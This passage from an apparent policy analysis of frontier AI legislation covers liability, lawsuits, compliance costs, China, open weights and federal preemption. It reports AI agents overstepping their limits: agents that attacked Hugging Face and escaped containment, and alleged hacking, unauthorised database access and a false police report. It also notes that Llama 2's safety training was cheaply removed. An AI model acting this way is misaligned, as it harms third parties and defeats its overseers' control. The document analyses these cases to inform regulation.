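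Letting a regulator update the thresholds avoids that risk, because the duty stays in force while the numbers change. This works only if the regulator uses the power, and the European Commission had still not updated its compute threshold by late July 2026. California leaves such changes to its legislature, which is slower but more democratic. Smith objects to the British amendment partly because Parliament would have little time to examine such broad powers. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting a regulator change technical definitions quickly while requiring a vote on new duties or penalties.

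Disclosure laws are the easiest to defend against the objection that legislation is premature, because they produce evidence for later rules. A requirement to report near misses would be useful whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right or Amodei is. If few reports arrived, sceptics would have better evidence than they have now. The objection is much stronger against a moratorium or a licensing system, which would restrict development for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small. It is therefore a better reason to choose some kinds of law over others than to have none.

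### Negligence and product liability

Anyone who thinks the science is too immature for a statute should not expect courts to manage much better under existing law, because judges face the same lack of knowledge as legislators. The claim that existing law suffices is still attractive, because courts can apply general principles to whatever happened and don't need to foresee every danger.

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Hugging Face could make a reasonable case on most of these points because OpenAI admits that its agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face would have more trouble recovering damages, since many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

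Causation would be much harder to prove if a criminal had used a model. Suppose a terrorist would have had a 6% chance of making a pathogen without a model's help and a 10% chance with it. If the attack succeeds, the probability that the model made the difference is (10 − 6) / 10, or 40%. Courts normally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, so the victims would lose every such case, even though the model made the difference in four out of ten successful attacks. If the chance without the model had been 4%, that probability would be 60%, and the developer might have to pay for all the damage. Courts sometimes relax the rule, but developers can't be sure when they will.

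Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable if its defective product injures someone, even if it took reasonable care. For years it was unclear whether software counted as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. A new EU directive explicitly includes software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

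That is an improvement for injured customers and bystanders. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not. An experimental model inside a laboratory is also not yet on the market. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also says that problems with existing protections include uncertain liability and the difficulty of tracing the cause of harm.

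The larger weakness is that nobody can claim damages until someone has been hurt, even if a developer's own tests show that a model's safeguards fail and the developer plans to release the model tomorrow. The prospect of paying later may make the company more careful, but that incentive is limited because the company cannot pay more than it is worth.

### The suit to halt frontier development

Some laws allow a court to act before harm occurs. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under an unfair competition law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the same law four days later, but did not ask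 for a halt to frontier AI development as a whole.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites both recent incidents and executives' warnings. The alleged incidents include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The insurance warning helps the plaintiffs' case because courts are more willing to issue an order before harm occurs when money could not repair the damage.

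Private plaintiffs under this law cannot claim damages, but they can ask a court to block a company's proposed conduct. They must first show that they have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation could meet this test by diverting its resources to fight the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to sue.

The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that the conduct is unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The hacking claim is the strongest because other laws already prohibit hacking, though they often require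 intent. No California statute bans the first two practices. The plaintiffs also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance, a flexible doctrine that would require the court to decide how much risk is unreasonable.

Executives' warnings don't settle that. Amodei's 25% estimate concerns the future of AI as a whole, but a judge would need to know how much of the risk comes from these companies' next models and how much an order would remove. The judge would also have to define which models the order covered, decide what would end it, and supervise five companies until then. California courts can decline unfair-competition cases that would draw them into complex policy questions better left to legislators or regulators. The plaintiffs could still win a narrower order, such as one on how companies contain agents during tests.

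Florida has asked for a more manageable order, which would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. It filed the motion in September, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny relays an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The timing doesn't prove that Florida caused the pause, because OpenAI was under pressure from several directions, but a lawsuit can influence a company long before a judgment. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' request by 13 November.

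The nonprofits complain that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable. A statute made that broadly true of medicines. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous chemical, and more than 100 people died. The law did not require safety tests before sale. Officials could act against the company mainly because it had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

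## The objections from cost, rivalry with China and concentration of power

A frontier law could be well timed and fill a gap in negligence law, yet still do more harm than good. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, industry groups called it a threat to innovation and a costly burden on the American AI economy, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Law*. Other critics fear that such laws would help China, protect the largest companies, or give the state too much power over what people can say and build.

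### What compliance costs

The objection from cost is that compliance takes a lot of staff and money but adds little safety. Rinehart (2025) makes both claims in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He thinks the New York act risks turning a technical problem into a bureaucratic burden, and that the real danger of AI-assisted weapons lies in access to the materials.

To estimate the burden, Rinehart asked several leading chatbots to read the bill. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 staff hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter operating expenses at $17.5 billion, which means Anthropic spends $562,000 about every four minutes. For a company with revenue just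 above $500 million, the smallest with full duties, that amount would be about 0.1% of revenue.

A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, and AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". The chatbots also read an earlier version that required yearly audits and banned unreasonably risky releases, so their estimates are probably too high for the final law. But even a cost a thousand times the highest estimate would be under 1% of what Anthropic now spends in a year.

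The best available figures for the EU come from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. The analysis compares compliance costs with the investment needed to build a model.

| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
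| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

For the largest model, the estimate covers five extra staff to run evaluations for more than five months, outside evaluators, and documentation and quality management. Some assumptions push the estimate up, such as salaries at San Francisco rates. However, The Future Society priced the European Parliament's draft rather than the final Act, and it left out cybersecurity. Protecting a model's weights from a determined government could cost far more than everything in the table.

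Some estimates are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, but that estimate dates from 2021, before the Act included any duties for general-purpose models. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports a German government estimate of about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards, but this is for a high-risk system. That expense might put a small firm selling hiring software out of business, but it would be negligible for a frontier developer.

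Frontier developers also do much of the required work already. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said the act largely replicates commitments that companies had made voluntarily (IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). A developer that has written a framework for the EU can reuse most of it in New York. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged even the most demanding parts of that draft mostly feasible for big companies, though he had other concerns about it.

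Delay is far more expensive than paperwork. The 45-day wait in the earlier example of prior approval would cost a developer about $600 million in sales, several hundred times The Future Society's estimate for the largest models. California and New York impose no waiting period. The EU's duty to reduce risk can delay a release if the developer has to fix a safeguard first, but that delay has a specific purpose. Cost is therefore a weak objection to reports and audits but a serious one to any rule that delays every release.

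### Evidence from data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is the obvious precedent for a costly technology law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied apps on Google's Play store in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half.

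Frontier laws are unlikely to cause an exodus like that. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including one person making a free game, while SB 53's full duties apply to a handful of companies with large legal departments. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many apps depended on. A closer equivalent would be a cap on computing for research, as in California's SB 27. Still, the study is a useful warning about estimates like Rinehart's, which count hours of legal work but not the value of products that nobody makes.

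### The claim that rules would help China

In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). President Trump had made the same argument in May, when he cancelled the signing of an order on pre-release testing a few hours before the ceremony. The version he signed in June cut the voluntary testing period from ninety days to thirty.

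On 19 November, at a summit in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because opposition to "robust" regulation would probably extend to an American statute, while opposition to "globalist" regulation would not necessarily do so.

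Trump's other statements that month don't settle the matter. Reuters published *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) ten days before the speech, and News Made Clear published *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026) the day after it. At the talks in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

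The argument from rivalry with China depends on three claims: an American lead makes people safer, binding rules would slow American developers enough to threaten that lead, and Chinese developers would not face a similar burden.

Trump has said that winning the competition would help address the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). This is plausible for military uses, where a rival's stronger model could be a direct threat. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American and the US lead over China did not help contain them.

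China's own record counts against the claim about burdens. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. Before releasing a model, developers must ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and it must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". This slowed Chinese companies at first. Some waited months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

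Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up. He gives more weight to researchers, capital and computing power, and says that greater access to capital and computing power has helped American companies regain some of their advantage over the past year. He also credits China's habit of issuing narrow rules quickly and revising them, which gave officials practice in dealing with the technology. China's experience shows that a country can regulate heavily and still compete, but its rules mainly cover the output of services offered to the public and leave internal research alone, so it doesn't show that every kind of rule would have so little effect on competitiveness.

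### How much of the lead a rule would cost

Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The table starts from that figure and assumes Chinese developers continue at their current pace.

| American rule | Lead after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and audits, with no waiting | 7 months | 7 months |
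| 45-day wait before each release | 5.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Development 10% slower | 5.8 months | 3.4 months |
| Development 50% slower | 1 month | 11 months behind |
| One-year moratorium | 5 months behind | 5 months behind |

A fixed wait before release reduces the American lead only once, because developers can work on the next model in the meantime. The wait also affects only what the public can use, not what the laboratory has built. A rule that slows research reduces the lead further each year. The loss is probably smaller than the table shows, since Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to imitate if the frontier moved more slowly.

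A law that covers everyone who sells in a market also covers foreign companies that sell there. A Chinese developer that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU has the same duties as OpenAI, so the AI Act gives it no advantage over American rivals among European customers. California's law applies less evenly in practice, since CSIS counted three models above the law's compute threshold in May and none was Chinese. AB 1's lower threshold would probably cover more Chinese models, but no market rule can cover a Chinese laboratory that doesn't release its model.

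American developers also fear losing to each other. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models take over the work of improving AI. A law that also bound those rivals would ease this pressure, as in the earlier example of two firms.

The objection is therefore strong against a long moratorium or a tight cap on research that the United States adopts alone. An agreement with China would answer it, but only if each country could check that the other was complying. The objection has little force against requirements to report incidents. A duty to secure model weights could help preserve the American lead, because a thief who copied the best American model would erase that lead immediately. The government can also protect the lead in other ways. Business Standard notes that, days before Trump's speech, Washington moved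 to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several countries.

### Rules that protect the largest companies

Economists have long worried that regulation protects established companies, and there are two reasons to expect this in AI. Some compliance costs are much the same for every firm, so they take up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Large companies also have the money and expertise to influence the rules.

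Fixed costs make compliance a larger share of the investment in smaller models. By The Future Society's figures, that share is 19 times as large for a model trained with 10^24 operations as for one trained with 10^26. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) warned that the overhead of keeping the required records could push some developers out of the market.

The GDPR again provides some evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside technology suppliers. In the week after enforcement began, that use fell by 15% for European users, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, partly because websites were more likely to keep Google and Facebook. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted in advertising. Something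 similar could happen in AI even if small developers are exempt, because customers such as hospitals might prefer a model from a company with a published framework and an auditor's report.

Revenue thresholds deal fairly well with the fixed costs. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York also exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. Anthropic had proposed limiting such duties to the largest developers to avoid burdening start-ups. Anthropic (2025) then endorsed SB 53, which takes the same approach.

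Licensing is more dangerous to competition, because waiting hurts a new company more than an established one. Suppose a start-up has $100 million in the bank, spends $20 million a month and has nothing to sell until officials approve its first model. A six-month review would bankrupt it, while an established company could keep selling its previous model. Exempting start-ups would solve this but, like a revenue threshold, would also exempt well-funded ones. It would be better to give officials a short legal deadline and have the state pay for the tests.

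Large companies' influence over the rules is harder to fix. CSIS found that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave input on nearly all the frameworks it compared, because so few firms work at the frontier. Many of the same campaign groups also took part, and some shared philanthropic funders. The laws passed so far show little sign of shutting out competitors, but they look like laws the largest companies could accept without changing much, which is also a form of capture.

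### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor other people's copies for misuse, ban users of those copies or repair their safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards cheaply. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Most duties that apply after release therefore do little to reduce the risks of open-weight models. A developer cannot report an incident it never hears about, and a withdrawal order would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The law has to apply before publication, when the useful question is how dangerous the model would be if someone removed its safeguards and trained it further for a harmful purpose.

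Open-weight developers objected to the RAISE Act, as they had to SB 1047. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded to promote open AI, argued that the act would lead providers of free models to prohibit New York companies from using them. Those companies would then have to pay for a model or use an outdated one. This fear was reasonable when the bill banned risky releases, but the final law contains no such ban. California also did not require developers to be able to recall a model. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required a developer to disclose whether it could shut down a model under its control, but not to keep that ability.

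Open weights let universities, small companies and countries with no frontier developer study and adapt a model without anyone's permission. If a law stops developers from publishing weights, it strengthens the few companies that sell access, so a safety measure increases the concentration of power. The law may also achieve little, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and an American ban would not stop people downloading them.

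These difficulties favour a narrower rule over a general ban on publishing model weights. A law could restrict publication only when a model was clearly more dangerous than those already public. The developer could first offer the model through its own website for several months, while officials watched how people tried to misuse it and owners of vulnerable systems prepared. The developer would lose some time but could still publish the weights if nothing went wrong.

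### Government control and free speech

A government that can stop a dangerous model may also be able to stop one it merely dislikes. The sensitive subjects in China's pre-release tests, for example, include both age discrimination and "incitement to subvert state power", according to Sheehan, so the same procedure can protect workers and enforce censorship.

American officials have also misused a security power against a developer. In August 2026, a federal court ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The designation followed a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The case justifies the fear of abuse, but the government did not need a frontier safety statute to do this, and a court stopped it. Trump wrote in September that "We already have tremendous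 CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as Roll Call reports.

How easily officials could abuse a new power would depend on its details. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the act expands that power at the expense of legislative oversight. The concern is stronger for a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, which would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. A safer statute would allow shutdown orders only for named physical dangers, such as biological weapons, and would bar orders based on a model's political opinions.

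Even a disclosure law raises a constitutional problem in the United States, because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak. Since the Supreme Court decided *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985, states have been able to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a contested subject.

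In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California found that parts of two of the state's disclosure laws probably violated the First Amendment. One law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech. The other required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children.

A developer could cite these rulings to challenge SB 53. A model's release date and intended uses are plain facts, but a summary of its catastrophic risk is a prediction about which experts disagree. California could reply that the earlier laws pushed companies to police lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is a good distinction, but a court might still rule that the state cannot make a company publish its opinion. Incident reports should be easier to defend because they mostly record events.

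An order not to publish model weights would raise a different free-speech claim. American appeals courts have treated source code as protected expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The claim is weaker for weights, since no one can read billions of numbers that way, but an open-weight developer would still make it.

### Lobbying and election spending

Companies and investors have spent heavily to influence these laws. Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms and industry groups were lobbying against the RAISE Act while it awaited the governor's signature. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000.

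Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. It had more than $100 million by late 2025, according to AllMind, and its backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to spend millions to keep Bores out of Congress because he had sponsored the RAISE Act. The group says it wants one national framework. Bores replied, "They don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever" (Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025)).

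Supporters of regulation have money too, though apparently less than opponents. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The same month, The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the industry.

Leading the Future's $100 million is nearly 180 times the highest estimate of what the RAISE Act would cost one developer in its first year. The comparison is loose because the super PAC covers AI policy in general, but its donors are evidently worried about something more than paperwork, such as liability, delay or stricter laws later. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* says that 2025 ended with major state bills "vetoed or passed in diluted form", and that the public fights hardened opposition in the industry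 and the White House.

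## State, national or international rules

It matters which level of government makes the rules, because frontier developers sell the same models in many countries and an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory can break into computers in any of them. In the United States, three states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has passed none, so Americans are also arguing about whether Congress should override the state laws.

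### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, federal law is supreme and can displace, or preempt, state law. Congress can do this expressly, by describing the state laws it overrides. Courts also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, or when a state law obstructs what Congress meant to achieve.

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling prevents states from going further. For example, states generally can't add their own safety requirements to the federal ones for medical devices.

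Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California could still require a report within 24 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling, even if 72 hours proved far too slow. The Clean Air Act takes a middle course for cars. It generally bars states from setting their own emission standards, but California can apply for permission to set stricter ones, which other states may then adopt.

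### From the 2025 moratorium to the Great American AI Act

In 2025, in the first serious attempt at preemption, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, without a federal standard to replace state rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called ten years "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried to revive the idea in November, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

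In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to CSIS, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law already violates the Constitution or a federal statute. That may be difficult, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states.

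In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large frontier developers would have had to write and carry out risk plans and report critical safety incidents. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

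The draft bill was a much better offer to the states than the moratorium, because it would have replaced their laws with a federal one. A critic in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) still objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers before Congress passed it.

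### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes one of the Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam, who called the bill "not perfect" but said it could pass.

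The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
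| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A start-up that spent $400 million a year and earned $20 million would count as large under this bill, with three-year totals of $1.2 billion in spending and $60 million in revenue. Its revenue would be far below the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53. But a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

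The definition of an incident is wider than California's. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have qualified if the agents' models were above the compute threshold.

#### Rulemaking

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year. These requirements could fix the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a company comply by promising little. They would also depend heavily on one official, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. An administration that disliked regulation could set very low requirements, and states could not set higher ones.

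The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law.

#### Licensed verifiers

An "independent verification organisation" would judge whether a very large developer's precautions were adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit of whether a company kept its own promises. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommended correction, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

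The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, but a lax verifier would risk losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Officials could also order a fresh assessment to check earlier findings, as in the Gujarat experiment. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a merely careless verifier would face little risk in court.

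The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports this arrangement because outside experts can change their methods as the technology changes, and because a market for verifiers might attract engineers from AI companies and people from the insurance industry. The shortage of qualified auditors that led Illinois to wait until 2028 would be a problem here too. The duty to hire a verifier does not begin until a year after the government licenses a verifier with capacity to take on the work.

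A more serious flaw in the standard that verifiers would apply is that it would require less care from developers of more useful models. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $10 billion, which a $4 billion precaution would remove. If the model's benefits were worth $50 billion, it would pass without the precaution. The ordinary test of reasonable care would require the precaution, because it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

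#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on new findings. The developer could get a hearing within 30 days of asking for one, but ordinarily could not challenge the order in court until it became final. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and an executive who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

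No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted to use export controls, as one did against Anthropic in June, would have to give a different reason.

### What the bill would do to state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it has no expiry date. A court might read "new" as sparing existing laws, but the sponsors clearly intend the clause to cover them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the clause's targets.

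State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that went a year without a framework could owe $365 million. In that respect, states would have stronger enforcement powers than they do now, but they could enforce only federal standards, and a federal suit over the same violations would put their suits on hold.

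States could also keep enforcing general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, should survive. It is less clear how much of California's new AB 1 would. Its incident deadlines and embedded evaluators fall within the three preempted areas, but a state order to stop training a model is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. A court might let the power to issue such orders stand, or might decide that it obstructs the federal system of emergency orders. Congress should settle the question in the text of the law.

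The bill could also leave a gap of several months between the end of the state laws and the start of much of what would replace them. It gives no separate starting date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin on enactment. Developers would not need a federal framework for another year, and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting.

### The House plans of November 2026

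On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Maloy likewise said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

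Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July text may therefore not be the version Congress considers.

Neither plan has much time, because bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless a plan passes within weeks, its sponsors will have to start again in the Congress elected in November. Either plan would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Trump's recent statements on regulation have been mixed. Talks on a separate Senate draft stalled in September.

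### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of preemption mostly object to a "patchwork" of state laws. Senator Ted Cruz uses the word, as do the FRONTIER Act's sponsors in a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Their other argument, that the federal government knows more about security, deserves more attention. It has intelligence on which foreign groups are trying to steal model weights, and secret information about nuclear weapons that testers need to recognise a dangerous answer. State officials usually can't see either. This is a good reason for federal officials to do the testing, but it does not justify preventing California from asking for an incident report.

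The first argument for state laws is that states act faster. California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier laws between September 2025 and July 2026, while Congress enacted nothing. CSIS also describes the states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. The FRONTIER Act already draws on that experience, with a definition of catastrophic risk nearly the same as California's and an audit clause that closely follows the one in Illinois. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, the Act's drafters would not have had these state laws to work from.

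In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for a strong federal floor. The coalition wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The FRONTIER Act is such an exchange for some duties but not others. It is stronger than California's SB 53 on stolen weights and the content of frameworks, but weaker on false statements. It punishes developers for false statements only in certain required documents, such as the reports on new models, whereas SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

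### Do the state laws conflict?

Two laws conflict in the strict sense only if a company has to break one to obey the other. Such a conflict is most likely in incident reporting, because the deadlines differ, but even there a company can obey both California's law and New York's. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, so the company can report to both states within 72 hours.

The other differences among the three laws don't prevent a company from meeting the main duties of all three. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each risk, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them, so one detailed document would satisfy both. Illinois requires an outside audit, New York requires registration, and California requires a whistleblower channel, and none of the three states prohibits any of these.

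Complying with many state laws duplicates work, though the cost is modest for the largest companies. The highest estimate for complying with New York's bill was $562,000 in the first year. If all 50 states passed such a law and a company could reuse nothing, it would pay about $28 million. Anthropic spends that in less than four hours, but it would be 5.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. In practice, such a company would reuse most of the work.

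One state could still order a developer to publish its safety test results while another ordered it to keep them secret because they could help criminals. Congress could resolve such a conflict by preempting only the state duties that a developer cannot meet together, which would leave present state laws in place.

The better argument against state laws applies to those that restrict development. If California capped the computing that five companies may use for research, as SB 27 would allow, it would slow the development of models available in Ohio, whose voters have no say in California's laws. Requiring incident reports would not affect other states in this way. It would make sense for Congress alone to set long-term limits on development, and for federal law to set minimum disclosure requirements that states could exceed.

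### Whether national rules are futile without a treaty

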